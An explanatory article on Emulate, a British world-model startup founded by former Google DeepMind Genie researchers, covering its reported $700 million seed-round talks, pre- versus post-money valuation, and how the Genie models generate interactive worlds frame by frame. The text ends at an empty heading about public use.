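# Emulate, the world-model startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, and its talks to raise $700 million

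## What is Emulate, and what was reported about its funding?

Emulate is a British artificial intelligence company that works on world models, which are AI systems that predict how an environment will change, including in response to a user's actions. Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball founded it in August 2026 after working on world models at Google DeepMind, where they helped develop Genie, a family of models that turn a short written prompt into a scene the user can move through. On 17 September 2026 the Financial Times and Bloomberg reported that Emulate was in talks to raise up to $700 million. The company has published almost nothing about itself, so public knowledge of it comes mostly from press reports on those talks and from the founders' earlier research. It is a different company from the American Emulate, which makes "organs on chips", small devices lined with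 living human cells for testing drugs.

### What a world model does

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small unit such as a word or part of a word. A world model predicts the next state of an environment, often as the next frame of video, based on an action as well as what came before.

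Suppose someone pushes a mug to the right when it is near the right-hand edge of a table. A language model asked what will happen can reply in a sentence that the mug will fall and may break. A world model receives a picture of the mug and the push, perhaps as a direction on a game controller or a movement of a robot's arm, and has to generate what a camera would see next. If the push is to the left, the mug has to stay on the table. If the user looks away and then back, the mug should still be there.

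Chatbots and world models therefore need different training material. A chatbot reacts to text, while a world model needs examples of actions matched frame by frame with their consequences, according to The Next Web's *Cambridge’s Worldmodeldata raises £7M to turn video games into AI training data*. Such records are rare, but video games produce them routinely because the game's software records each button press along with the picture that follows. Worldmodeldata, a startup in Cambridge, licenses these records from game makers to sell to AI laboratories.

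The line between the two fields is not sharp. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes world models as working towards simulation of the physical world "instead of or in addition to" working with language, and Genie takes instructions in words. *A talk on world models*, a university lecture, raises for discussion whether language models and video generators already count as world models. The answer depends largely on the definition. A program that generates a convincing film of a falling mug but gives the viewer no way to push it does not meet the definition above, because it does not take actions as input.

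An agent, not the world model, makes the decisions. An agent is a program or robot controller that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The lecture introduces the relation between the two with everyday cases such as catching a ball or crossing a street, where a person has to act before the outcome arrives and so relies on a prediction of it. An agent could similarly try out several movements in a world model, compare the predicted results and carry out the movement that turned out best. Alternatively, it could learn inside the model before going into the real environment, much as a pilot practises in a flight simulator.

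### The company and its founders

*Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) mentions training robots and agents, as well as creating games and virtual worlds. These uses would make for quite different businesses. A company could sell access to a simulator and let customers find a use for it, or it could keep the simulator to itself, train agents in it and sell those. Emulate has not said publicly which of these it intends to do, if either.

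According to TWIML AI's *Jack Parker-Holder*, a profile from his time at Google DeepMind, Parker-Holder aimed to train world models on data from across the internet to provide unlimited training environments for "embodied AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and "embodied" means that it acts in an environment through some kind of body. His aim suggests that Emulate may build simulators mainly for training agents, with games as a secondary use. But this was a researcher's statement of his interests from before the company existed, and Emulate's investors may want something that earns money sooner.

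The same profile lists a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, an honorary lectureship at University College London and, before those, seven years in finance. According to Dina, he was one of the principal researchers on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, and McGill and Ball were in the same world-model team. There may be other founders, since Noriega (2026), in *Exinvestigadores de Google DeepMind crean una startup*, an article for the Argentine news site Infobae, names the three as "among" the founders. Noriega also says the company operated in stealth, meaning without a public presence.

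Emulate is an independent company that has to develop its own technology. Its three founders brought valuable experience of building systems like Genie, but the company started without the Genie models, which stayed at Google DeepMind, and without Google's computers to run them on. Google DeepMind has continued to develop Genie without the founders. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October, with sound and more advanced physics.

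Little else about Emulate is public. It has announced no products or customers. It has not described its technical method, so the expectation that its models will resemble Genie is an inference, though a natural one. Its staff size is not public, and neither are any contracts for computing power, which is likely to be among the largest costs for a company of this type.

### The terms in the September reports

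The $700 million would come in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The term refers to the company's stage, so a seed round can be any size. Emulate's would be more than fifty times as large as Worldmodeldata's £7 million seed round.

According to Dina's account of the two newspapers' reports, Emulate was in advanced talks for a round led by the venture capital firms Index Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners. A lead investor negotiates the price and main conditions, and usually invests a large part of the money. Creandum, a European venture capital firm, would take part without leading. How much of the $700 million each firm would invest is not public.

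The Financial Times added that the parties had not yet agreed the terms, which might still change. "Up to" $700 million also means the sum could be smaller. Bloomberg asked the company and its prospective investors for comment. Creandum declined, and Emulate, Index and Lightspeed did not provide any. So nobody involved in the deal has confirmed any of the figures on the record. This is common in news about private companies' fundraising, which tends to come from people who know about the talks and may have their own reasons for wanting a figure published.

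### Was $3.7 billion the value before or after the investment?

The two newspapers gave different figures for what the company was worth, and to see whether they really disagree one needs two terms. The pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new investment. The post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. If a company is worth $3 million by agreement and an investor puts in $1 million, the company is then worth $4 million and the investor owns a quarter of it. In general:

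investors' share = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

Each valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price per share that new investors accept, not an amount anyone has paid. Emulate would receive at most $700 million.

Dina reports that the Financial Times put Emulate's pre-money valuation at $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $3 billion before the new funds. Noriega, who also relies on the Financial Times, treats $3.7 billion as the possible post-money valuation. On that reading the two news reports agree, because adding the $700 million Emulate is seeking to $3 billion gives $3.7 billion.

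| If $3.7 billion is the value... | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | New investors own | Existing owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the investment | $3.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.7 billion | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| before the investment | $3.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $4.4 billion | 15.9% | 84.1% |

In a $700 million round, the founders would give up about three percentage points more of their company at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion than at $3.7 billion. Investors would pay 23% more per share at the higher valuation. If Emulate raised $500 million instead, the new investors would own 14.3% of the company at the lower valuation and 11.9% at the higher one.

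The first row of the table is more likely. The gap between the newspapers' valuations exactly matches the size of the round, and there would be no particular reason for that if they had simply heard different valuations. 新浪财经 (2026), the finance service of the Chinese portal Sina, summarised the Financial Times as reporting a valuation close to $4 billion, which fits a final value of $3.7 billion better than one of $4.4 billion. This is weak evidence, since a journalist may well put the pre-money figure in a headline. 东方财富网's *DeepMind前研究人员创办的AI初创公司据报拟融资7亿美元 估值或达30亿美元* (2026), a brief on the Chinese site Eastmoney, gives about $3 billion pre-money, but it attributes the figure only to unnamed reports and may be repeating Bloomberg.

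However, Dina compared the two newspapers, noticed that their numbers differed and still described both as pre-money, which is less likely to be a careless error than a loose phrase in a short summary. Both papers may also have been right at different times, if the price changed during negotiations. It is safest to describe Emulate as worth about $3 billion before the investment and $3.7 billion after it. A post-investment value of $4.4 billion is possible but less likely.

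### Status in December 2026

By 6 December 2026, no news outlet had reported that the round had closed or that Emulate had launched a product. The latest substantive coverage dates from September. Vazquez (2026), in *Exinvestigadores de Google DeepMind crean una startup*, reposted Noriega's article for a Mexican science site on 25 September, when the deal was still under negotiation.

Eleven weeks without news is weak evidence about the outcome of the talks. A private company has no duty to announce an investment, and one that has worked in stealth may prefer to wait until it has something to show. The talks may equally have slowed, changed in size or failed. There is no report that Emulate has raised the money, whereas BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported on 2 December that another AI startup, Discovery Loop, had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round.

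Some online articles present Emulate's round as finished. DoNews' *英国AI初创Emulate完成种子轮融资，估值达37亿美元* (2026) reports in its headline that the company has completed its seed round at a valuation of $3.7 billion, but its text describes the round as only about to be completed. It also wrongly calls Genie Emulate's core product, and a notice at the foot of the page states that an AI model generated the article. The article gives $3.7 billion as the post-money valuation, but with errors like these it cannot count as evidence of whether the figure is pre-money or post-money. Noriega's headline also overstates the round's progress by reporting that the startup "reaches" a valuation of $4 billion in a month, although the article itself makes clear that the talks were still open and the figure was not final.

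Better evidence may come from Companies House, the British register of companies. A British company that issues new shares has to file a return there within a month, stating how many it issued, what the buyers paid for them, and how many shares it now has in total. Multiplying the price per share by that total gives the post-money valuation, or something close to it, which would settle whether the figure is $3.7 billion or $4.4 billion. But if the investors buy shares in a foreign parent company instead of the British company itself, the register may show very little.

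## How does a world model like Genie work?

Genie and most systems like it generate a world one frame at a time, a frame being a single still picture in a video. At each step the model estimates what the next frame is likely to be:

p(next frame | past frames, past actions)

Here p means probability, the vertical bar means "given", and the past actions include the button that the user has just pressed. The model estimates probabilities because the past rarely determines exactly what comes next. Suppose a player opens the door of a house seen only from outside so far. There may be a kitchen or a hallway behind it. Predicting the average of the two would produce a blur, so the program picks one possibility at random, with more likely ones picked more often. If it picks the kitchen, the kitchen becomes part of the past, and later frames should agree with it.

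A model that has learned this single step can generate a video of any length by taking each new frame as input for the next one. This is called autoregressive generation, and chatbots use it too. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, write out the rule for LingBot-World 2.0, an open world model from the company Robbyant. For frames x₁ to xₙ and actions a₁ to aₙ, it amounts to:

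p(x₁, …, xₙ | a₁, …, aₙ) = p(x₁ | a₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, a₁, a₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ)

No term on the right depends on a later frame or a later action. Many video generators instead produce all the frames of a clip together, so the end of the clip can influence its beginning. An interactive world cannot be generated this way, because the user has not yet decided what to do next.

### The first Genie

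*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The work was done at Google DeepMind, and Parker-Holder was one of the project's leaders. Most of the components already existed. Researchers had built world models for years, and earlier "playable video" systems had learned controls from unlabelled footage, though only for scenes like those in their training clips. The first Genie was a much larger model that could turn an unfamiliar picture, such as a hand-drawn sketch, into a playable scene.

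Genie was trained on public internet videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. A keyword search produced 55 million 16-second clips, about 244,000 hours in total, but many showed menus or streamers' faces. The team rated 10,000 videos by hand, which took about ten hours, and trained a small classifier on the ratings to filter the rest. This left 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours, at 10 frames a second and a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels. Of two models with 580 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the one trained on the smaller, cleaner set produced more realistic video.

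The system has three parts. The first, a video tokenizer, compresses the frames. A frame of 160 by 90 pixels consists of 43,200 numbers, since each pixel has a red, green and blue value. The tokenizer divides the frame into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and gives each square one token from a codebook, a learned list of 1,024 entries. A grid of 40 by 23 squares covers the frame, so each frame becomes 920 tokens. This is consistent with the 1.9 million tokens that Bruce and colleagues count in 128 clips of 16 frames. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. It is trained together with the part that produces the tokens until the decoded picture closely matches the original.

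The tokenizer also uses earlier frames, so a token can carry information about movement as well as appearance. Bruce and colleagues found that it gave better pictures and better control than a tokenizer that handled each frame separately.

All three parts are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, in which tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of tokens. Sixteen frames contain 14,720 tokens, which makes about 217 million pairs. Genie alternates between layers that compare tokens within one frame and layers that compare tokens at the same position across frames. This takes about 14 million pairs, roughly a sixteenth as many.

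### Learning controls from video that does not record them

A video of someone playing a platform game shows the character jumping but not which button the player pressed. Earlier world models generally needed a record of such actions, which nearly all video on the internet lacks. Genie's second part, the latent action model, infers the missing action from the change between frames.

It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and has to describe the change between them with one of eight codes. The decoder receives the frames so far and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. Each code carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, but the decoder can predict most of the picture from the earlier frames. If a character is standing on a ledge, the ledge and the sky will probably still be there a tenth of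 a second later. The earlier frames don't show whether the player will jump, so this is the most useful information for the code to carry.

Nobody labels the codes, but after training, each code had much the same effect in different scenes, and Bruce and colleagues could recognise left, right, jump and "do nothing" among them. A new user has to find out what each code does, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar game controller.

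However, nothing in this procedure ties the codes to the player's actions. A code could equally come to represent an enemy appearing or a camera moving, if that best helped the model reconstruct the next frame. Platform games suit this method because one character's movement accounts for much of what is hard to predict. A film of a busy street, with many people moving independently, would probably be harder. More codes can capture more kinds of change, and Bruce and colleagues found a benefit from adding them, but doing so also made the worlds harder for people and AI agents to play.

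The researchers also trained a separate model with 2.5 billion parameters on videos of robot arms, leaving out the actions included with some recordings. It learned codes that moved the arm up, down or left from different starting pictures. Latent actions could therefore ease the shortage of recorded controls for a company like Emulate, in robotics as well as in games.

Recorded controls are still useful, though, even with latent actions. For LingBot-World 2.0, Gao and colleagues combined web video and first-person recordings with synthetic data from games and the Unreal Engine, a program for building 3D games. They used the synthetic data partly because it includes exact control signals for actions such as jumping, attacking and driving. They consider these signals difficult to recover reliably from ordinary video.

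### From a key press to a new picture

The third part, the dynamics model, makes the prediction. It has 10.1 billion of the system's 10.7 billion parameters. During training, the program randomly hides between half and all of the tokens in the input frames, and the model learns to predict the right tokens from what remains and from the latent actions. Bruce and colleagues trained versions of increasing size, from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and each larger version made smaller errors. They then trained the final model on 942 billion tokens with 256 of Google's AI chips.

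When someone plays, the system works as follows:

1. The user supplies a starting picture, and the tokenizer converts it into tokens.
2. The user presses a key that stands for one of the eight codes, and the program looks up that code in the action codebook. Apart from this codebook, the latent action model is no longer needed, because the user now supplies the actions.
3. The dynamics model takes the tokens and the action and fills in the tokens of the next frame over 25 rounds, so that the later choices can fit the earlier ones.
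4. The tokenizer's decoder turns the new tokens into a picture.
5. The new tokens join the history, and the system waits for the next key.

To measure whether the keys really control anything, Bruce and colleagues took a real video and generated it again in two ways, once with the actions that the latent action model had inferred from it and once with random actions. They compared both results with the real frame using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of similarity between pictures, in decibels:

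ΔPSNR = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred actions) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random actions)

If the actions had no effect, the two generated frames would be about equally close to the real one and the difference would be near zero. At the fourth frame, a version with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 decibels, meaning the squared error was typically about 55% larger with random actions. A similar version whose latent action model received tokens instead of raw pixels scored 1.33, or about 36%, which suggests that the tokenizer discards some information about movement. A high score shows that actions affect the picture, but does not guarantee that "jump" produces a convincing jump.

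A test with CoinRun, a simple platform game used to train agents, gives stronger evidence that the codes mean something. Bruce and colleagues used the latent action model to label videos of an expert playing, and trained an agent to predict which code the expert would choose. They then used a small set of expert play with known buttons to match each code to a real button. With as few as 200 such samples, the agent solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout. The matching ignored what was on the screen, so the codes must have had a fairly constant meaning.

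Google DeepMind did not release the trained model or its data. But the paper includes instructions for a small version that trains on one chip in under a week, and *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes an outside reimplementation of all three parts for CoinRun. The basic method is therefore open to anyone, including Emulate, though a model built with it would be far from a usable product. The first Genie could take only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, into account and generated about one frame a second.

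### What changed in Genie 2 and Genie 3

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoregressive latent diffusion model of 3D worlds, which makes frames in a different way. "Latent" means that an autoencoder first compresses each frame into a smaller grid of numbers, much as the tokenizer did. These numbers would normally be continuous, not rounded to the nearest entry in a codebook.

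Diffusion is a method of generating data by removing noise. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, training mixes a real frame x with random noise ε:

noisy frame = (1 − s) × x + s × ε

The noise level s runs from 0, a clean frame, to 1, pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − x, the difference between the noise and the clean frame, which indicates the direction of the clean frame. To generate a new frame, the program starts with pure noise and moves towards a clean frame in several steps. In Genie 2, a large transformer does this for each frame, using the earlier frames and the user's actions.

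Genie 2 also uses classifier-free guidance to make the user's actions count for more. In its usual form, the network makes one prediction with the action and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without action + w × (prediction with action − prediction without action)

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger w strengthens the action's effect. The value of w used in Genie 2 is not public.

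Users control Genie 2 with a keyboard and mouse instead of eight unnamed codes. Parker-Holder and colleagues do not explain how the model learned to connect these controls with video. The model may have learned from recorded controls, from latent actions that someone later matched to keys, or from both. Their published examples came from a slow version of the model. A faster version ran in real time, but with lower picture quality.

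*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) discloses even less about how its model works. The model generates frames autoregressively, and for each one it must take into account a history that grows as the user explores. It has no explicit 3D model of the scene, such as a map that stores the position and shape of every object. If a tree is still there when the user turns back, it's because the model has learned to generate frames that agree with earlier ones. Ball also presented Genie 3 at a research workshop, but the abstract, *Genie 3* (Ball and Spencer, 2025), covers only what the model can do.

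| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10.7 billion | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Training data | 30,000 hours of 2D game video | a large video dataset, otherwise undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Form of each frame inside the model | tokens from a codebook | compressed "latent" frame | undisclosed |
| How it makes the next frame | fills in hidden tokens | diffusion | autoregressively, otherwise undisclosed |
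| Controls | eight latent actions | keyboard and mouse | navigation controls and text |

Genie 3 is probably also a diffusion model, since its predecessor was and most similar systems from 2025 and 2026 are, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter do not say so. Genie 4 adds models from Google's Gemini family, which, according to Hadsell and colleagues, do some of the reasoning that keeps its worlds coherent.

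### Why errors build up

The obvious way to train an autoregressive model is teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict the next frame from real past frames. When someone uses the model, however, the only real frame is the starting picture, and the model has to continue from its own output. That output contains small flaws of a kind that never appeared in training, so the model handles them slightly badly and adds new flaws to the next frame. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. It leads to a gradual decline called drift, in which colours shift, textures smear and objects lose their shape.

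Tiny errors can add up to visible drift. If every frame came out 0.1% brighter than the one before, nobody would notice the change, but after a minute at 24 frames a second the picture would be about four times as bright as it should be (1.001¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 4.2). Random errors would partly cancel out, but drift is often not random. *LongForcing* (2026), a paper from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, tracked 20 generated videos and found that the average values inside the compressed frames tended to shift in the same direction in all of them.

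The change from codebook tokens to continuous values may have made this harder to avoid. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) points out that next-step prediction becomes unstable more easily with continuous data such as video than with text or codebook tokens. A likely reason is that choosing the nearest codebook entry removes very small errors, while continuous values preserve them.

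Diffusion Forcing addresses this problem by adding a separate random amount of noise to each frame of a training video, so the model learns to predict from a history that is partly unreliable. During generation, the program labels the newest frames as slightly noisy, even though they look finished, and the model then relies on their details a little less. In tests on videos of Minecraft and a simple 3D maze, Chen and colleagues' model remained stable for 1,000 frames, well beyond the length of its training clips, while the same network trained with teacher forcing soon broke down. These were small models, and the paper left open how the method would work with large ones.

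Random noise only approximates the mistakes a model really makes, as *Causal-rCM* (2026) notes. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model generate video during training as it does in use, producing each frame from the frames it has already generated. Once the generated video has departed from the real one, there is no longer a correct next frame to compare it with, so the training judges the generated video as a whole. In one common method, two other networks estimate how typical the video is of good videos and how typical it is of the model's current output, and the difference between the two estimates shows how the model should change.

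Self Forcing works well within the length of video that the model generates in training, but *Rolling Forcing* (2025) still found severe errors beyond that length. *LongForcing* tackles this by having the model generate longer videos in training, arguing that a long video can be bad even when each short stretch of it is good. Every five seconds of a walk through a town might look natural while the town slowly turns into a different one. Training that checks only five seconds at a time cannot detect this.

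In its main experiment with video generated from text, *LongForcing* increased the practice length from 81 frames to 321, or from about 5 seconds to 20. A score for drift at 59 seconds fell from 67.46 to 31.91. In a blind comparison, twenty people preferred the model with longer practice in 72% of judgements and the other in 16%. For an interactive model, a score for following the user's actions over 60 seconds rose from 64.39 to 88.26, but a model with 161 frames of practice followed actions worse than one with 81.

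The paper also gives a formula that shows why recovery matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a generated world is checked at regular intervals. A world in good condition has a chance a of being degraded at the next check, and a degraded one has a chance r of having recovered. If both chances stay constant, the probability that the world is degraded approaches a ÷ (a + r). With a = 1% and no recovery, 63% of worlds that start in good condition would be degraded after 100 checks, and eventually all would be. If r were 9%, the share would never rise above 10%. A model that can repair its mistakes may therefore not need to be especially accurate at each step to run for a very long time.

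Some developers now report very long runs. *LongForcing* includes pictures from sessions of up to 24 hours, and Gao and colleagues describe an hour with LingBot-World 2.0 in which they saw no loss of quality. But the developers selected these demonstrations of their own models, and their results conflict. In a ten-minute comparison in *LongForcing*, LingBot-World 2.0 developed oversaturated colours and repetitive textures. That comparison comes from a competitor and may have used scenes that better suited the competitor's own model.

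The cause of drift is not fully understood either. *Trajectory Forcing* (November 2026) cites earlier findings that colour shifts and blurring persist even when training removes exposure bias, the mismatch between real and generated histories, so this mismatch cannot be the whole cause. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several kinds of remedy and concludes that none eliminates drift. There is evidence, though, that the best methods have extended stable generation from seconds to many minutes, and in some cases hours.

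### Why speed and memory conflict

Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. The first Genie took about a second to generate a frame and ran its dynamics model 25 times per frame, so each run took up to 40 milliseconds. On the same hardware, a real-time version would have time for only one run per frame.

Developers therefore use distillation, training a fast model to do in a few steps what a slower one does in many. The Self Forcing model needs four steps, according to *Deep Forcing* (2025). If it generated 24 frames a second, one at a time, each step could take only about 10 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues ran it in real time on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Reducing the number of steps is not enough, though. *ABot-World-0* (2026), which describes a world model that runs on one desktop graphics card, argues that users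 are affected more directly by the delay between an action and the first frame that shows its effect, the frame rate the system can sustain, and the memory it needs.

A model can also save time by predicting less often. The model in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) makes 10 predictions a second and turns them into 20 frames. LingBot-World 2.0 reaches 60 frames a second partly because a separate program adds intermediate frames to smooth the motion. The frame rate a viewer sees can therefore be higher than the rate at which the world model itself runs.

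Memory makes the time limit harder to meet. One minute at 24 frames a second is 1,440 frames, and a model needs some access to all of them to remember a house from a minute ago. Suppose each frame takes 1,000 tokens. The real number for Genie 3 is not public. The first Genie used 920, but a 720p picture like Genie 3's has 64 times as many pixels, so 1,000 assumes much stronger compression. One minute would then be 1.44 million tokens. With ordinary attention, the model would have to compare each of a new frame's 1,000 tokens with all 1.44 million. That is 1.44 billion comparisons per frame, in every layer of the network and at every step. Doubling the length of the memory would double this work, but the model would still have only 42 milliseconds per frame.

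Transformers store intermediate results for past tokens in a key-value cache to avoid processing the whole history again for each frame. This saves computation but uses memory. The next table assumes a network with as many layers and attention heads as the first Genie's dynamics model, ordinary attention, and two bytes for each stored number. Under these assumptions, the cache takes about 0.9 megabytes per token.

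| Assumed tokens per frame | New tokens per second | Tokens in one minute of memory | Size of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 | 144,000 | 0.13 terabytes |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 1.44 million | 1.3 terabytes |
| 10,000 | 240,000 | 14.4 million | 13 terabytes |

In the middle row, the cache is several times larger than the memory of a large AI chip today. The system would have to read the whole cache at least 24 times a second, and each user would need a separate one because each has a different history. No sensible developer would build a world model exactly this way, but the calculation shows how much memory and data transfer a practical design has to save. Each way of saving them has a drawback.

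One way to shrink the cache is to compress several frames into one. The models in *LongForcing* store 321 frames as 81 compressed ones, which would reduce the cache to about a quarter of its size. But they also generate three compressed frames at a time, or about 12 ordinary ones, which is half a second of video at 24 frames a second. If the user presses a key just after the model starts generating a group, it has no effect until the next group.

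Another way is to discard part of the history. Self Forcing has a rolling cache that drops the oldest frames as new ones arrive, so the computation needed for each new frame stays constant however long the session lasts. LingBot-World 2.0 keeps the parts of the history that seem most relevant to the user's current action. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that when a user returns to a place that is no longer in the model's memory, the model tends to generate it afresh. A world can therefore look sharp for an hour and still have a different house at the end of the street each time the user returns. The long demonstrations mostly concern drift, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

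Developers can also keep a record outside the main network. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, lists dedicated memory systems and explicit 3D reconstructions among the available methods. A 3D reconstruction can store a building once instead of in hundreds of frames, so the building will be in the same place when the user returns. Such reconstructions are less suited to things that move or change. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame.

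Google DeepMind reports that Genie 3 can recall details from up to a minute earlier while running at 720p in real time, but does not explain how the model does this in the 42 milliseconds available for each frame. Emulate's founders presumably know, but how much of that knowledge they can use in a new company depends partly on their obligations to Google, which are not public.

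## What did the founders' models achieve at Google DeepMind?

Between early 2024 and August 2025, Genie went from slow, tiny 2D scenes to 3D worlds that ran in real time and stayed largely stable for several minutes. Of Emulate's three founders, only Parker-Holder worked on the project from the start. Ball was first credited on Genie 2 and McGill on Genie 3. More than twenty colleagues shared the work on each version.

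### The founders' research before Genie

One of Parker-Holder's main subjects before Genie was automatic environment design, in which a program generates practice levels for an agent and makes them harder as the agent improves. Parker-Holder lists several papers on this, including *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. It is zero on an impossible level, where no agent could score higher, and on a level the agent has mastered. A high-regret level is good practice because the agent could learn to solve it but has not done so yet.

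A method like this can only choose among levels that its software can build. In *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an interview for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's a16z speedrun newsletter, Parker-Holder recalled that in 2022 he and his colleagues lacked environments varied enough to train general agents. They decided to train a model to generate them. Genie was first meant for training agents, and the team noticed only later that people enjoyed playing with it.

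Ball's doctoral research was about getting agents to learn from less experience. He had previously worked on video game agents at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. Stephen Roberts supervised both Ball and Parker-Holder at Oxford, and Ball's website lists papers on world models that the two wrote together in 2020 and 2021. In *Augmented World Models* (2021), they and two colleagues trained an agent inside a model learned from recordings of a single simulated environment. They distorted the model's predictions during training so that the agent would cope if the physics later changed, for example if a robot's body became heavier.

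These early models were tiny compared with Genie. They predicted short lists of numbers, such as the angles and speeds of a simulated robot's joints, rather than pictures. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (2023), which ML Anthology lists among Ball's papers with Parker-Holder, came closer to Genie 2's method by using diffusion to generate extra training data for agents.

Their interest in training agents seems to have lasted. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, based on a May 2026 interview with Parker-Holder and a Google product manager, reports that the Genie team was thinking mainly about robotics and disaster simulation, and less about games. The interview took place three months before Parker-Holder co-founded Emulate, so it is better evidence of the company's likely direction than his older profiles.

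Much less is known about McGill. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's announcement of Genie 3 lists a "Matt McGill" among the people who made key research and engineering contributions. The list is alphabetical and doesn't give anyone's task, so it is unclear how much of the work he did.

### How much of Genie was the founders' work?

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People credited | 25 authors | 32 authors | 23 key contributors and 50 partners in the work, besides advisers and others |
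| Parker-Holder | one of four project leaders | leader | co-leader |
| Ball | commented on a draft | one of ten key contributors | one of the 23 |
| McGill | no credit | no credit | one of the 23 |

Only the Genie 1 paper explains who did what. It credits Parker-Holder with leading the project and with research on the dynamics model, which predicts the next frame. He shares credit for the original concept with Ashley Edwards and Tim Rocktäschel. The paper credits Edwards, Jake Bruce and Aditi Mavalankar with the research on latent actions, which made it possible to learn controls from ordinary video. None of these four colleagues is among Emulate's named founders.

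Only Parker-Holder belonged to the core group for all three models. Eight people who led Genie 2 or made key contributions to it were also key contributors to Genie 3. Two of them, Parker-Holder and Ball, went on to found Emulate. The other six include Stephen Spencer, Genie 2's technical leader, who presented Genie 3 with Ball at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Emulate has not said whether any of the six has joined it.

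Shlomi Fruchter, the other leader of Genie 3, had co-led Veo 2, Google's video generator, and helped create GameNGen, which simulated the game *Doom* in real time. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that he and Fruchter began working together when Genie 2 was too slow and its pictures were worse than those of the best video models. Some of Genie 3's most visible improvements were therefore in areas where the experience came from Fruchter. Emulate's founders have valuable knowledge of how the combined system works, but they would have to hire replacements for much of the team that built it.

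### How Genie improved

| | Genie 1 (2024) | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 by 90 pixels, enlarged to 360p for demonstrations | not given at launch | 720p |
| Speed | about 1 frame a second | slower than real time, except in a version with worse pictures | 24 frames a second |
| Length of a stable session | not given | usually 10 to 20 seconds, at most a minute | a few minutes |
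| Memory | 16 frames | not given, but it could redraw things that had gone out of view | up to about a minute |

Genie 3 generates larger images than Genie 1 and more of them each second, producing about 1,500 times as many pixels per second. Some of this gain may come from using more or faster chips for each user. Google DeepMind has not published how many chips Genie 3 needs, so outsiders can't tell how much more efficient the method became.

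Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote in their announcement of Genie 2 that it could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Parker-Holder later told a16z speedrun that its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds, which fits the earlier claim if a minute was the best case. The announcement of Genie 3 calls it Google DeepMind's first world model to allow interaction in real time, but a faster, lower-quality version of Genie 2 also allowed this.

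Genie 3's memory is shorter than its sessions, so a place the user left two minutes ago may have changed when they return.

The evidence for these figures also weakened from one model to the next. Bruce and colleagues published tests of Genie 1 that other researchers could examine. For Genie 2 and Genie 3, Google DeepMind published recordings it had chosen, but did not measure how often a world stayed consistent or define "largely consistent".

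### World events and Genie 3's limits

Genie 3 accepts text during a session as well as at the start, a feature Parker-Holder and Fruchter call "promptable world events." While exploring, a user can type an instruction to change the weather or add an object or a character, and the change appears in the frames that follow. Genie 2 accepted only a picture as its prompt.

Such events could help researchers test agents in situations that are rare or dangerous in reality. A researcher could have an agent drive the same road twice, with a deer running out on the second drive. The comparison would be useful only if the model showed the deer, the road and the braking car realistically, and the announcement gives no measurements of how realistic these are.

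Parker-Holder and Fruchter name five limits of Genie 3. An agent can directly perform only a narrow range of actions, and it doesn't necessarily cause the events in its world. For example, a door might open because someone typed that it should, without the agent learning to turn a handle. Genie 3 also has trouble with several independent characters interacting in one world, which matters for multiplayer games and for simulating a busy street. It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy. Text in its worlds is often legible only if the user's description included it, and sessions last minutes rather than hours.

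Another weakness, Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun, is that motion tends to die down in scenes with a lot of movement. This would be easy to miss in a still picture or a short clip, but it would make a car chase of little use as a game or as driving practice.

### What happened when the public tried it?

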